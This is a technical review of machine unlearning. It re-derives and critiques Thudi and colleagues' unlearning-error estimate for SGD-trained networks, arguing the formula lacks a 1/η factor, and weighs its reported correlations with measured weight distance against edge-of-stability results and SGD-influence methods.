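Large language models are usually trained in several stages on different data, and the order of the stages affects the final weights. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) use a linear model to prove that, because of this, unlearning methods that use only gradients of the data to be forgotten can't always match retraining. Two networks train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then unlearn the same examples by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on those examples. Along directions where this loss curves upward, ascent makes the gap between the networks' weights grow exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of them can still behave like a given retrained network.

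Even if each order has its own retrained network as a target, two unlearned networks that keep moving apart can't both stay close to their targets, because the distance between those targets is fixed.

Yu and colleagues found a similar dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on a set of responses in one of four fine-tuning stages, then applied the same gradient ascent to unlearn them. The average log-probability of the responses fell by 14.9 if the model had learned them in the first stage and by 2.9 if it had learned them in the last. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover methods that also use the retained data.

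### Should evaluations drop weight distance?

Researchers disagree about whether weight distance is a good measure of unlearning. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing image unlearning, scores the distance to the retrained network layer by layer. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) defends distance measures as standard practice and cites Thudi and colleagues. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) calls weight distance "common but flawed" and compares the networks' outputs instead.

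Alkhatib and colleagues want to drop the comparison with a retrained network because retraining doesn't always remove the behaviour that prompted the unlearning request. For example, an image generator produced pictures of SpongeBob even though its training data contained none. They would rather have the owner guarantee that the network produces a given kind of unwanted output at most, say, 1% of the time. They concede that such a guarantee may not satisfy data-protection law, which mainly concerns how the owner processes personal data rather than what the network produces.

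Output tests can also miss information that remains in the network. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) used several methods to remove 100 classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The unlearning looked successful by accuracy, but the internal representations of all the unlearned networks were still more like the original network's than like the retrained network's. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers with about 50% accuracy on the forgotten examples could return to nearly 100% after further training on the retained data alone. A retrained network didn't recover this way. The paper also links resistance to such recovery to properties of the weights, so the weights are still worth examining even if the distance to one retrained network summarizes them poorly.

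Even a verification error of zero would not prove to an outside auditor that the data had been deleted. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, conclude that an auditor cannot establish from the final weights alone which data went into them, and so has to examine the procedure that produced them.

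## Unlearning error: deriving an estimate from a single training run

Measuring verification error requires a retrained network, so Thudi and colleagues work out algebraically how each batch affects the final weights. This gives them a way to delete an example by computing only one gradient, and an estimate, called unlearning error, of the distance that remains afterwards. However, the published formula is missing a factor of 1/η, and it measures the curvature effects of the whole run, even though the deleted example usually causes only a small part of them.

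### Two steps of SGD

Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on batch i and Hᵢ for its Hessian, both at the initial weights w₀. The first step gives w₁ = w₀ − ηg₀. The second step uses the gradient of batch 1 at w₁, which differs a little from g₁ because the weights have moved. If the weights move by a small vector d, this gradient changes by about H₁d. Here d is −ηg₀, so

gradient of batch 1 at w₁ ≈ g₁ − ηH₁g₀

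and the weights after two steps are

w₂ ≈ w₀ − η(g₀ + g₁) + η²H₁g₀

The sum in brackets is the same whichever batch comes first, but the last term depends on the order because it describes how training on the first batch changed the gradient of the second.

In a network with one weight and a loss of ½(w − c)² on an example with value c, each example pulls the weight towards its own value. Suppose w₀ = 0, η = 0.1, and the first example has c = 10 and the second c = 2. At w₀ the gradients are −10 and −2, and the curvature is 1. The formula gives 0 + 0.1 × 12 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.1. SGD moves the weight from 0 to 1 and then to 1.1, so the formula is exact here, as it is for two steps on any quadratic loss. If the examples swap places, the first sum still contributes 1.2, but the last term changes from −0.1 to −0.02, so the final weight is 1.18.

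### From two steps to t steps

For t steps, Thudi and colleagues repeat the substitution and get

wₜ ≈ w₀ − η Σᵢ gᵢ + Σᵢ f(i)

f(i) = −ηHᵢ( −η Σ gⱼ + Σ f(j) ), with f(0) = 0

where the sums inside f(i) run over all earlier steps j < i. The bracket in f(i) approximates how far the weights have moved by step i, and multiplying it by −ηHᵢ corrects that step for the movement. The first two corrections are

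f(1) = η²H₁g₀

f(2) = η²H₂(g₀ + g₁) − η³H₂H₁g₀

The starting point w₀ can be any set of weights, including those of a pre-trained network. In that case the expansion describes only the training that follows pre-training.

The recursion assumes that each batch's Hessian stays constant as the weights move. For a non-quadratic loss, changes in curvature add further terms of order η³, so the expansion is complete only up to η².

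*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same second-order expansion for one epoch to explain why moderately large learning rates often give better test accuracy. *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations* (2025) proves it again and states that the learning rate times the number of steps must be small enough for the cube of that product to be negligible. At a learning rate of 0.1, one epoch of 390 steps gives a product of 39. Low curvature can compensate for a large product, but the expansion is unlikely to hold over a long run.

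### Single-gradient unlearning

The first sum is easy to correct for a deleted example x\*. In a batch of b examples, x\* contributes 1/b of the averaged gradient, and over m epochs it comes up m times. Since the expansion takes all gradients at w₀, these m contributions are identical, and one can undo them by adding

(ηm/b) × gradient of the loss on x\* at w₀

to the final weights. With η = 0.01, five epochs and batches of 32, the factor is about 0.0016. Thudi and colleagues call this single-gradient unlearning. It takes about as much computation as one training step, or less, since the gradient covers only one example.

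In the two-step example, suppose we want to delete the first training example. Retraining without it gives a weight of 0.2, which is 0.9 away from the original weight of 1.1. Adding ηg₀ = −1 back to the original weight gives 0.1 instead. The verification error, the distance between this weight and the retrained one, is therefore 0.1, which equals the size of the neglected term η²H₁g₀.

For batches of more than one example, the factor ηm/b also depends on how the retraining program handles the missing example. If it averages over the remaining b − 1 examples, each of them gets slightly more weight, so the first-order correction should use the gradient of x\* minus the average gradient of the other examples in its batches. This average can be large at randomly initialised weights, because nearly every example still pulls the network towards a better fit.

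Thudi and colleagues switched off three common features of training to match their derivation:

- **Learning-rate schedules.** If the rate changes, the factor ηm has to become the sum of the rates at the steps that used x\*.
- **Data augmentation.** The network sees a different version of x\* in each epoch, so one gradient no longer covers them all.
- **Momentum.** With a momentum of 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the weights by about ten times η times its length, so adding back the plain amount would undo only a tenth of the effect.

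They also describe taking the gradient at the final weights in their experiments, whereas the derivation takes it at w₀. The update then depends on that run's floating-point noise, so their density bound no longer applies.

### Why the method leaves the second sum alone

The η² part of the second sum contains one product Hᵢgⱼ for every pair of steps j < i, or t(t − 1)/2 products in total. A batch used at one step appears in t − 1 of these products, one for each other step, and removing its influence means computing all of them.

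A program can multiply a Hessian by a vector without writing out the matrix, but each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Thudi and colleagues conclude that removing these terms would take as much computation as training if each batch held one example. For larger batches of b examples, they put it at 1/b of the computation of training, because only one example in the batch has to be removed.

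The actual reduction in computation is smaller. The products with later steps multiply the gradient of x\* by the Hessian of a whole later batch, which requires a pass over all b examples. The products with earlier steps all share the Hessian of the batch that contains x\*, so a program can add up the earlier gradients first and multiply once. The amount of computation therefore depends mostly on how much training follows the example's first appearance, which comes early if the example is used in every epoch.

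The expansion uses Hessians at w₀ throughout, so in a long run each complete epoch adds the same total, which needs computing only once. The terms with η³ and higher powers would still remain.

### From the second sum to the published formula

Instead of removing the second sum, Thudi and colleagues estimate its length. They simplify it in four steps.

**Keep only the η² term.** This leaves

η² Σᵢ Hᵢ (g₀ + … + gᵢ₋₁)

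They argue that η is usually 0.1 or less, so η² outweighs η³ and all higher powers. But the higher powers also have many more terms. After t steps, the η² part has about t²/2 products and the η³ part has about t³/6. For a single weight with curvature h, the η³ part is (t − 2)ηh/3 times as large as the η² part. With η = 0.01 and h = 10, this ratio is 0.27 after ten steps and 33 after a thousand.

When the gradients come in random order, the first i of them add up on average to i/t of the total. Thudi and colleagues replace this partial sum with i(wₜ − w₀)/t, as if the weights had moved from start to finish in a straight line at constant speed. If the weights move far away and then return, their final change is small, so the formula gives a small value even if the curvature effects along the way were large.

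Multiplying a vector by the Hessian Hᵢ lengthens it by at most a factor of σᵢ, the largest singular value of Hᵢ. For a Hessian, this is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The paper also calls σᵢ the square root of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is a mistake that would turn a σᵢ of 10 into 3.2. The bound is tight only if the weights moved along the direction of highest curvature. If the unit vector along the weight change has a component of 0.1 in that direction and the curvature is zero in all others, the true factor is 0.1σᵢ.

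The step numbers i add up to t(t − 1)/2, so with σ as the largest of the σᵢ, the estimate is at most

η² · (‖wₜ − w₀‖/t) · σ · t(t − 1)/2

**Average the singular values.** Because the maximum can make the result very loose, Thudi and colleagues use the average over steps instead. If nine batches have a σᵢ of 5 and one has 50, the average is 9.5. The final formula is

e = η² · (‖wₜ − w₀‖/t) · σ_avg · (t² − t)/2

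Unlearning error e is zero when t = 1, since a single step has no earlier step to affect it, and when there is no curvature. In both cases single-gradient unlearning is exact to this order. But the first two simplifications replaced exact quantities with approximations, and after the last one e is no longer an upper bound, even on the η² term.

### The missing factor of 1/η

The error is in the straight-path step. To first order, the total weight change is

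wₜ − w₀ ≈ −η Σ gⱼ

so the total gradient sum is about −(wₜ − w₀)/η. Thudi and colleagues use wₜ − w₀ itself. The minus sign disappears when they take the length, but the factor 1/η does not. Putting it back cancels one power of η:

corrected e = η · σ_avg · ‖wₜ − w₀‖ · (t − 1)/2

The loss ½hw² provides a check because each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηh, so the exact answer is known. Let h = 1, w₀ = 1, η = 0.01 and t = 10. The η² term is η²h²w₀ × t(t − 1)/2 = 0.0001 × 45 = 0.0045. The final weight is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.9044, so the weight change is 0.0956. The corrected formula gives 0.0043, close to the true value of 0.0045, while the published one gives 0.000043. The corrected formula is slightly off because the weight changes more slowly as it approaches the minimum.

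A second check works for any loss. Multiplying the loss by ten and dividing the learning rate by ten leaves plain SGD unchanged, apart from rounding, so every weight distance stays the same. The curvature rises tenfold, so ησ_avg stays the same, and so does the corrected formula. But η²σ_avg falls to a tenth, and the published unlearning error falls with it.

If every run uses the same learning rate, the published values are all too small by the same factor, which doesn't affect a Pearson correlation. Thudi and colleagues keep the rate constant within each run and don't list it among the settings they varied in their largest comparison. So the slip probably didn't affect the strong correlations they report between unlearning error and verification error.

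Comparisons across learning rates need separate treatment. The two runs in the table have the same σ_avg of 10, the same weight change of 5 and the same product of learning rate and steps.

| Learning rate | Steps | Published e | Corrected e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 24.8 | 248 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 250 |

The corrected values are nearly equal, but with the published values the run with the lower learning rate looks ten times better for unlearning. An owner who chose a learning rate by minimising the published formula would partly be minimising the mistake in that formula.

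The corrected formula also makes it easier to see when the expansion fails. In the second run, the published value of 2.5 is half the weight change of 5, which looks reasonable for a correction. The corrected value of 250 is fifty times the weight change, so the η² term can't be a small correction. The ratio of the corrected value to the weight change is ησ_avg(t − 1)/2, which reaches 1 after 21 steps.

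The one-weight bowl can reproduce these numbers. With h = 10 and w₀ = 5, a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.01 take the weight almost exactly to zero, a change of −5. The first-order term of the expansion is −500 and the second-order term is 24,975. Later terms are larger still, but they alternate in sign, and all the terms together sum to −5. Even the corrected formula underestimates the second-order term by a factor of a hundred, because it takes the gradient sum from the actual weight change, and the gradient shrank as the weight approached the bottom. The second-order term also doesn't measure the effect of deleting a step, which is almost zero here because a run of 999 steps ends at nearly the same point.

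### Why e should not equal the distance

Suppose the expansion does hold. After single-gradient unlearning, the first-order terms of the unlearned and the retrained network match. Let S be the second sum of the original run and S′ that of the retraining run. The verification error is then

‖S − S′‖

whereas e estimates the length of S alone. The two runs share nearly all their batches, so most of S cancels when one subtracts S′.

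Counting the products gives a rough idea of how much remains. With 1,000 steps there are 499,500 products at order η², and a batch used once appears in 999 of them, or 0.2%. If all products had the same length and direction, removing the batch would account for only 0.5 of the corrected value of 250. But gradients partly cancel in the sum, so one batch's share could be larger. For one example in a dataset of n, used once per epoch, the same calculation gives about 2e/n, whatever the batch size.

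Thudi and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Without an added penalty, unlearning error was 85.10, about 20 times the verification error of 4.35. The missing factor can't explain the difference, because restoring it would make unlearning error even larger.

By the triangle inequality, ‖S − S′‖ is at most ‖S‖ + ‖S′‖, so small curvature effects in both runs imply a small verification error, as long as the expansion holds. This gives some reason to expect e to rank training set-ups by verification error, since less curvature and less movement lower the bound on how much the runs can differ. But a small verification error doesn't imply small curvature effects, because S and S′ can both be large and almost identical.

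e also can't rank examples within one training run, because x\* doesn't appear in the formula. An ordinary picture of a cat and a mislabelled one that strongly affected training get the same unlearning error. An owner can compute e before applying any unlearning method, which Thudi and colleagues present as an advantage. This is an advantage for comparing recipes, but e provides no information about a particular deletion request.

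### What to log, and what it costs

The learning rate and the number of steps come from the training recipe. Computing the weight change requires two checkpoints, w₀ and wₜ, which together take up about 2.2 MB for ResNet-20. The curvature takes more work to obtain.

Power iteration is a common way to find the largest singular value. It starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly multiplies v by the Hessian and rescales the result to length 1. The component along the direction of highest curvature grows fastest, so v turns towards that direction, and the factor by which each multiplication lengthens v approaches σᵢ. A simple way to approximate each product is to compute the gradients at w and at w + εv, for some small ε, and divide their difference by ε.

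Computing σᵢ this way at every step would take far more computation than training, since 20 iterations with two gradients each require 40 gradient computations per σᵢ. Thudi and colleagues point out that one can compute σᵢ only every few steps, because e uses an average. Computing it every 100 steps would still add about 40% to the computation of a training run, and every 1,000 steps about 4%. The formula uses Hessians at w₀, so an owner who has kept w₀ and a record of the batches can also compute the σᵢ values after training.

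According to *Descend or Rewind?* (2025), certified unlearning methods, which formally guarantee deletion, are computationally intractable in modern deep learning when they need Hessians or Hessian-vector products. Unlearning error requires less, because it uses one number per sampled batch and a rough value is enough.

An owner who saves more checkpoints doesn't need the straight-path assumption. The weight change up to step i, wᵢ − w₀, can replace the gradient sum directly, which gives

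Σᵢ ηᵢ σᵢ ‖wᵢ − w₀‖

where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i. With a constant rate, a constant σ and a straight path, this reduces to the corrected formula. It also allows for learning-rate schedules and for runs that wander and return. It still expands around w₀, however, whereas methods that expand around the stored path itself avoid that limitation.

### The formula in later work

Two papers on pruning, which removes weights from a network by setting them to zero, have adopted the derivation along with its η² scaling. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) applies it to a network in which a mask m marks the weights that remain. It reports an error of order

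η² t ‖m ⊙ (wₜ − w₀)‖ σ(m)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and σ(m) is the largest singular value for the remaining weights. From this it concludes that pruning a network first makes unlearning more accurate.

The missing 1/η hardly affects that argument, because it compares networks at the same learning rate. More seriously, the paper describes the quantity as the weight distance between the unlearned and the retrained network, but the proof bounds only the second-order term of one run. The formula also favours pruning only if the remaining weights move about as far as before, and they may have to move farther to fit the data. The paper's experiments are better evidence for its conclusion. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, several unlearning methods came closer to retraining in accuracy and membership inference when the network was sparser.

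*The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to update which weights are pruned from a network after some of its training data are deleted. Its final expression has the length of the remaining weights where the derivation has the weight change, so it depends on how large the weights are instead of how far they moved.

As support, Xiao and colleagues cite measurements of the KL divergence between their updated networks and networks retrained and pruned again from scratch. For five of the six unlearning methods they tested, the divergence was higher with 95% of the weights pruned than with 40%. If the curvature and the individual weights stay about the same, their formula predicts the opposite, because pruning more weights shortens the vector of remaining weights. KL divergence and weight distance don't always rise and fall together, so these measurements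 neither refute nor support the formula.

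## Unlearning error tested against the measured distance

The derivation gives little reason to expect unlearning error e to equal verification error, but e could still rank training set-ups correctly. Thudi and colleagues tested this by retraining image classifiers and a small language model and measuring the distances. They reported correlations between 0.81 and 0.998, but in several of the tests the number of steps or the weight change alone would probably have predicted the measured distance about as well.

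### Skipping one batch

For each set-up, the test goes as follows:

1. Train a network for N steps to get the starting weights w₀.
2. Train it for t more steps to get the original network, and compute e from those t steps.
3. Go back to w₀ and train on the same batches without the first one, to get the retrained network.
4. Apply single-gradient unlearning to the original network.
5. Measure the verification error v, which is the distance between the result and the retrained network.

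The original and the retrained network are paired runs that differ in one skipped update, so no other change in the data can inflate the distance. But skipping one update is a much smaller change than deleting an example, which would remove it from every epoch. In most of the tests N covers several epochs, so both networks had already learned from the skipped batch before they reached w₀. If t covers more than one epoch, both networks also train on the same examples again later.

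The unlearning update differs from the theory in its size and in using the gradient at the final weights instead of at w₀. Its formula multiplies the gradient of the whole batch by η/b, but an SGD step moves the weights by η times that gradient. With batches of 32, the correction would therefore undo only about 1/32 of a step, unless the gradient is a sum over the batch rather than an average.

Under either reading, the correction is probably small compared with v. In the language-model test, v was 4.35 without any added penalty. Even at a learning rate of 0.1, a step of that length would need a gradient of length 43.5. The measured v is therefore probably close to the distance before any unlearning, and the tests mainly show how well e ranks the distance between paired runs.

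| What varied | Network and data | Correlation of e and v |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, from random weights | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.934 |
| Steps, after 80 epochs of training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.967 |
| Strength of a training penalty | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 |
| Strength of a training penalty | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| Strength of a training penalty | DistilBERT, film reviews | 0.998 |
| Several settings at once | ResNet-18 and VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 |
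| Several settings at once | ResNet-18 and VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 0.88 |
| Several settings, amnesiac unlearning | CIFAR-10 | 0.91 |
| Several settings, amnesiac unlearning | CIFAR-100 | 0.81 |

### Two quantities that grow with time

The first two tests varied only the number of steps, t. The paper's main text gives 15,625 steps for both runs, but the figure caption gives 7,812 for the run from random weights. Both describe the length as five epochs. Five epochs of CIFAR-10 take about 7,812 steps with batches of 32 and 15,625 with batches of 16, so the caption is probably right and the batch size differed between the runs.

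The design of the test is a bigger problem than the inconsistency. Any two quantities that grow steadily over a run are highly correlated, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Over evenly spaced steps, t and t² have a correlation of 0.97, and even √t and t² reach 0.90. Thudi and colleagues also found that e grew almost linearly with t in runs from random weights. If e is nearly linear in t, the number of steps would have correlated with v almost as well as e did, and counting steps requires no Hessians.

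### A penalty designed to lower unlearning error

The formula for e suggests three ways to make a network easier to unlearn: train for fewer steps, reduce the curvature, or move the weights less. Training for fewer steps lowers e but also lowers accuracy. Thudi and colleagues tried adding a penalty to reduce the curvature, but it didn't help, so they concentrated on the weight change.

They first tried ordinary weight decay, which penalises the length of the weight vector. After 20 epochs of pre-training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 had an e of 161 without weight decay, 421 at a strength of 0.01 and 87 at a strength of 0.1. For VGG-19, the corresponding values were 109, 347 and 176. Weight decay doesn't reliably lower e because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of w₀. For example, a single weight that starts at 5 with a loss of ½(w − 6)² moves to 6 without a penalty, a change of 1. Adding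 ½w² to the loss shifts the minimum to 3, so the final weight is smaller but the change increases to 2.

The paper's own proposal, the standard-deviation (SD) penalty, acts on the network's outputs. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. The penalty adds γ times the standard deviation of the raw scores to the usual cross-entropy loss, where γ sets the penalty's strength.

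With two classes, one can work out the effect exactly. Let d be the gap between the score of the right class and that of the wrong one. The standard deviation is then d/2, and the loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−d)) + γd/2

Here e is the base of the natural logarithm. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. With γ between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of d = log(2/γ − 1), where the network gives the right class a probability of 1 − γ/2. For γ = 0.1, the best gap is 2.9 and the probability is 95%. For γ = 0.5, they are 1.1 and 75%. When γ is 1 or more, the best gap is zero, so the penalized loss gives no reason to separate the classes.

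In a linear classifier whose two scores start out equal, the smallest weight change that produces a gap of d is proportional to d. A smaller target gap therefore requires less weight change. This argument covers only one example and a linear model, but the penalty did reduce the weight change in ResNet-18.

The table shows unlearning error and accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs of pre-training, with e computed over one further epoch.

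| γ | ResNet-18: e | ResNet-18: accuracy | VGG-19: e | VGG-19: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132.5 | 77.1% | 141.7 | 77.7% |
| 1 | 101.8 | 74.5% | 123.2 | 76.8% |
| 5 | 98.3 | 73.2% | 113.3 | 77.2% |
| 15 | 86.2 | 68.5% | 78.8 | 65.3% |
| 20 | 11.5 | 34.7% | 27.9 | 31.2% |

At γ = 5, the penalty lowered e by 26% and accuracy by 3.9 percentage points in ResNet-18. In VGG-19, it lowered e by 20% and accuracy by only 0.5 points. At γ = 20, e was very low, but the networks were of little use as classifiers.

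The penalty usually helped less later in training. After 30 epochs of pre-training, γ = 5 lowered e by only 4% in VGG-19 but by 38% in ResNet-18. The 4% difference could easily be chance, because e varies by about that much or more between runs whose set-ups appear to be the same. The paper's tables for weight decay and for the SD penalty both include networks trained without either, and the values of e for these networks after 20 or 40 epochs of pre-training on CIFAR-10 differ by about 5% to 15% between the tables.

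### Ranking well, predicting badly

When only the penalty strength varied, the correlation between e and v was 0.96 in ResNet-18 and 0.81 in VGG-19. In ResNet-18, the average curvature stayed almost unchanged after some early fluctuation, and the learning rate and number of steps were fixed, so e was nearly proportional to the weight change. The weight change alone, which an owner can compute from two checkpoints, should therefore have a correlation with v close to 0.96. Thudi and colleagues don't report correlations for the step count alone or the weight change alone, so their results don't show what the full formula adds.

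The paper lists both e and v for DistilBERT, so these results can be examined more closely. The network was pre-trained on the film reviews for three epochs, and both e and v cover one more epoch. The first row is for the network without the penalty.

| e | v | e/v | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.10 | 4.35 | 19.6 | 92.1% |
| 85.89 | 4.27 | 20.1 | 92.5% |
| 71.73 | 3.43 | 20.9 | 92.4% |
| 31.98 | 1.57 | 20.4 | 92.7% |
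| 8.91 | 0.57 | 15.6 | 92.1% |
| 5.60 | 0.43 | 13.0 | 87.2% |
| 2.57 | 0.48 | 5.4 | 85.0% |

The penalty worked much better here than on the image classifiers. In the fifth row, v is 87% lower than without the penalty, and accuracy is almost the same. Beyond that row, accuracy fell by five to seven points and v hardly improved.

As a ranking, e does well, with only two of the 21 pairs of rows in the wrong order. These are the first two rows and the last two, and the values of v are very close in both pairs. As a direct estimate, e is about 20 times too large for most rows and about 5 times too large for the last.

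The straight line v ≈ 0.19 + 0.047e fits the seven rows well, with each measured v within 0.2 of it. An owner who had retrained a few networks could use such a line to predict the distance for others trained in nearly the same way. An owner who can't retrain any would have to rely on a slope found on another kind of network, and the experiments don't test whether the slope carries over.

Although e is larger than v in all seven rows, it is not a safe upper limit on v, because of the rescaling problem described earlier. If the loss were a hundred times larger and the learning rate a hundred times smaller, v in the first row would still be 4.35, but the published e would fall to 0.85.

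### Many settings at once

The broadest test covers 160 set-ups on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Thudi and colleagues varied the pre-training from 10 to 80 epochs, the batch size from 32 to 128, the strength of the SD penalty, the network, and the batch size used to compute the Hessian. The correlations of 0.90 and 0.88 are more convincing than the earlier ones because several settings changed at once. A straight line through the points would account for about 80% of the variation in v.

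However, part of this correlation comes from the difference between networks trained with and without the penalty, since the penalty lowered both e and v. Such a difference can produce a high correlation even if e and v are uncorrelated within each group. For example, if two equally large groups like this have averages four within-group standard deviations apart in both quantities, the overall correlation is 0.8.

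An owner would want to know how well e ranks networks that are accurate enough to use. At the strongest penalty, where e was lowest, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 were often less than 50% accurate on CIFAR-10. Excluding such networks would narrow the range of e and could lower the correlation considerably.

The batch size for computing the Hessian, one of the settings in the list, can't affect v because it changes only how the experimenter measures curvature, not the training. Smaller batches tend to give a larger top eigenvalue, because the unusual curvature of individual examples averages out less. Two values of e are therefore comparable only if the experimenter computed both Hessians on batches of a suitable, consistent size.

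### Amnesiac unlearning gives similar correlations

Thudi and colleagues repeated the comparison with amnesiac unlearning, which *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) introduced. To delete an example, the owner subtracts the logged updates of every batch that contained it.

This also removes what the network learned from the other examples in those batches, so it needs some fine-tuning afterwards if there are many of them. The log for the ResNet-20 run of 78,000 steps, with 1.1 MB per update, would take about 86 GB, though an owner who knows in advance which data are sensitive can store only the updates that involve them.

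*Amnesiac Machine Learning* acknowledges that the result differs from retraining even when only one batch is affected, because the later updates are left unchanged. Single-gradient unlearning leaves the same second-order effect in place.

Over 104 set-ups, the correlation between e and v was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100. Thudi and colleagues take this as a sign that e might also work for other unlearning methods. If the skipped batch is again the first one after w₀ and is used only once, its recorded update is −η times its gradient at w₀. Subtracting that update is the same step as single-gradient unlearning in the derivation. The amnesiac test would then be closer to the theory than the main test, which uses the gradient at the final weights.

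Both versions gave similar correlations, which suggests that the unlearning update had little influence on the result. A likely explanation is that v mostly reflects how far a training recipe drives two runs apart after any small disturbance, since the final distance in the perturbation experiments hardly depended on the size of the initial change. More steps and larger movements give the runs more opportunity to separate, and they also increase e.

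Floating-point noise also disturbs training. A control pair trained on identical batches would show how much of v the noise causes, but Thudi and colleagues don't describe one. If such a pair ended up nearly as far apart as the others, e would rank runs by how unstable training is in general, not by the effect of the skipped batch.

### The learning rate sets the curvature

The curvature σ_avg takes more computation than any other part of the formula, and it may add little information. On a quadratic loss with one weight, gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that when a network is trained on the full dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, also called the sharpness, tends to rise to about 2/η. It then hovers at or just above that value while the loss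 continues to fall unevenly.

A feedback effect keeps the sharpness there, as Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis explain in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026). Growing swings along the sharpest direction push the weights towards flatter regions, the swings shrink, and the sharpness can rise again. Sun and colleagues derived a similar cycle for a simplified network.

With small batches, noise in the gradient keeps the swings going even below the limit, so the sharpness of the full loss settles lower. Liao and colleagues estimate that it settles below 2/η by

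ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

where α measures how strongly training raises the sharpness, β how strongly the swings lower it, and σᵤ² how much the gradient noise varies along the sharpest direction. If α and β stayed the same, halving the batch size would double the noise variance and therefore the gap. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found no such simple rule in their experiments, where the gap also depended on the network, the dataset and the initial weights. The two results are compatible if α and β change with the batch size.

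Unlearning error uses the curvature of individual batches, not of the full loss. Andreyev and Beneventano also measured batch curvature, in image classifiers trained with SGD at a constant learning rate η. What they call batch sharpness settled at 2/η for every batch size they tried. It is the average of gᵀHg divided by the average of ‖g‖², where g and H are a batch's gradient and Hessian, so it measures curvature along each batch's own gradient. The average largest eigenvalue of the batch Hessians, which is close to what σ_avg measures, settled between 2/η and 4/η.

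They also changed the learning rate partway through training. Raising it caused a brief spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness settled at the new, lower value of 2/η. Lowering it let the curvature rise again. So the curvature changes with the learning rate even when the network and the data stay the same.

Suppose a run has reached this regime. Putting σ_avg = 2/η and σ_avg = 4/η into the corrected formula for e gives

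(t − 1) · ‖wₜ − w₀‖ and 2(t − 1) · ‖wₜ − w₀‖

The learning rate cancels, and the curvature can change the result by at most a factor of two. An owner could therefore rank set-ups by the number of steps times the weight change, without computing the Hessians.

The same calculation undermines Thudi and colleagues' view that the high correlations are evidence that the mathematical basis of e holds despite the approximations. Over one epoch of 1,563 steps, the corrected estimate of the second-order term would be at least 1,562 times the entire weight change, far too large for the expansion to hold. If these networks trained near the edge of stability, e must rank set-ups for some other reason. One possibility is that longer and larger movements tend to separate the runs.

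It isn't certain that they did. The tests used plain SGD at a constant learning rate, as Andreyev and Beneventano did, and σ_avg didn't change under the SD penalty, as one would expect if the learning rate determined the curvature. But Andreyev and Beneventano studied only image classifiers, mostly on subsets of 8,000 or 32,000 images, and their detailed results on the largest eigenvalue come from networks trained with a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows it to increase. A short fine-tuning run like that of DistilBERT may never reach that level, in which case σ_avg could still be informative.

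### Narrow conditions and few later tests

All these correlations come from training with a constant learning rate and without momentum or data augmentation, which made the image classifiers much less accurate. The ResNet-18 code that Thudi and colleagues started from reaches 93% on CIFAR-10, while their baseline networks reached about 77%. DistilBERT's accuracy stayed high, but it is a small language model, with roughly 66 million weights.

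A learning-rate schedule would be a particularly hard test. Cutting the rate shrinks each step but can also let the curvature rise, so a formula with a single η and an average σ would mix two phases of training. Momentum changes both the size of the steps and the curvature at which training becomes unstable.

Neither of the two pruning papers that adopted the formula tested it against measured weight distances. The theoretical result in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* is about deleting a single example by gradient ascent, but the paper's experiments delete 10% of the training data or a whole class.

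When gradient ascent was used to unlearn a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from ResNet-18, pruning 95% of the weights reduced the average gap to a retrained network, over four measures of accuracy and membership inference, from 4.3 to 3.1 percentage points. When a whole class was deleted, the average gap shrank only from 7.1 to 6.4 points, even though the gap in accuracy on the retained data grew from 7.4 to 12.3 points. None of these measures shows whether e ranked the weight distances correctly.

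## Estimates from the stored training path: SGD-influence and metagradients

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) estimates the whole vector between the weights of two paired runs, one with a given example and one without it. The goal was to find training examples that make a network less accurate, so that people could inspect and remove them. The method follows the path that training took, which avoids two problems with unlearning error. Unlearning error has no term for the deleted example, and the expansion behind it takes every gradient and Hessian at the initial weights, so it becomes inaccurate over long runs.

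### Following one example through the run

The second run leaves out the example x\* wherever it occurs but still divides by the original batch size b, so the other examples count as much as in the first run. Hara and colleagues call the difference w′ − w the SGD-influence of x\*, and its length is the weight distance.

Suppose x\* comes up once, at step s. The two runs are identical until then. At step s, the original run moves by an extra −(η/b)g\*, where g\* is the gradient of the loss on x\* at the current weights, so the gap is (η/b)g\*. Each later step multiplies the gap by about I − ηH, which after T steps gives

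w′_T − w_T ≈ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ··· (I − ηH_{s+1}) (η/b) g\*

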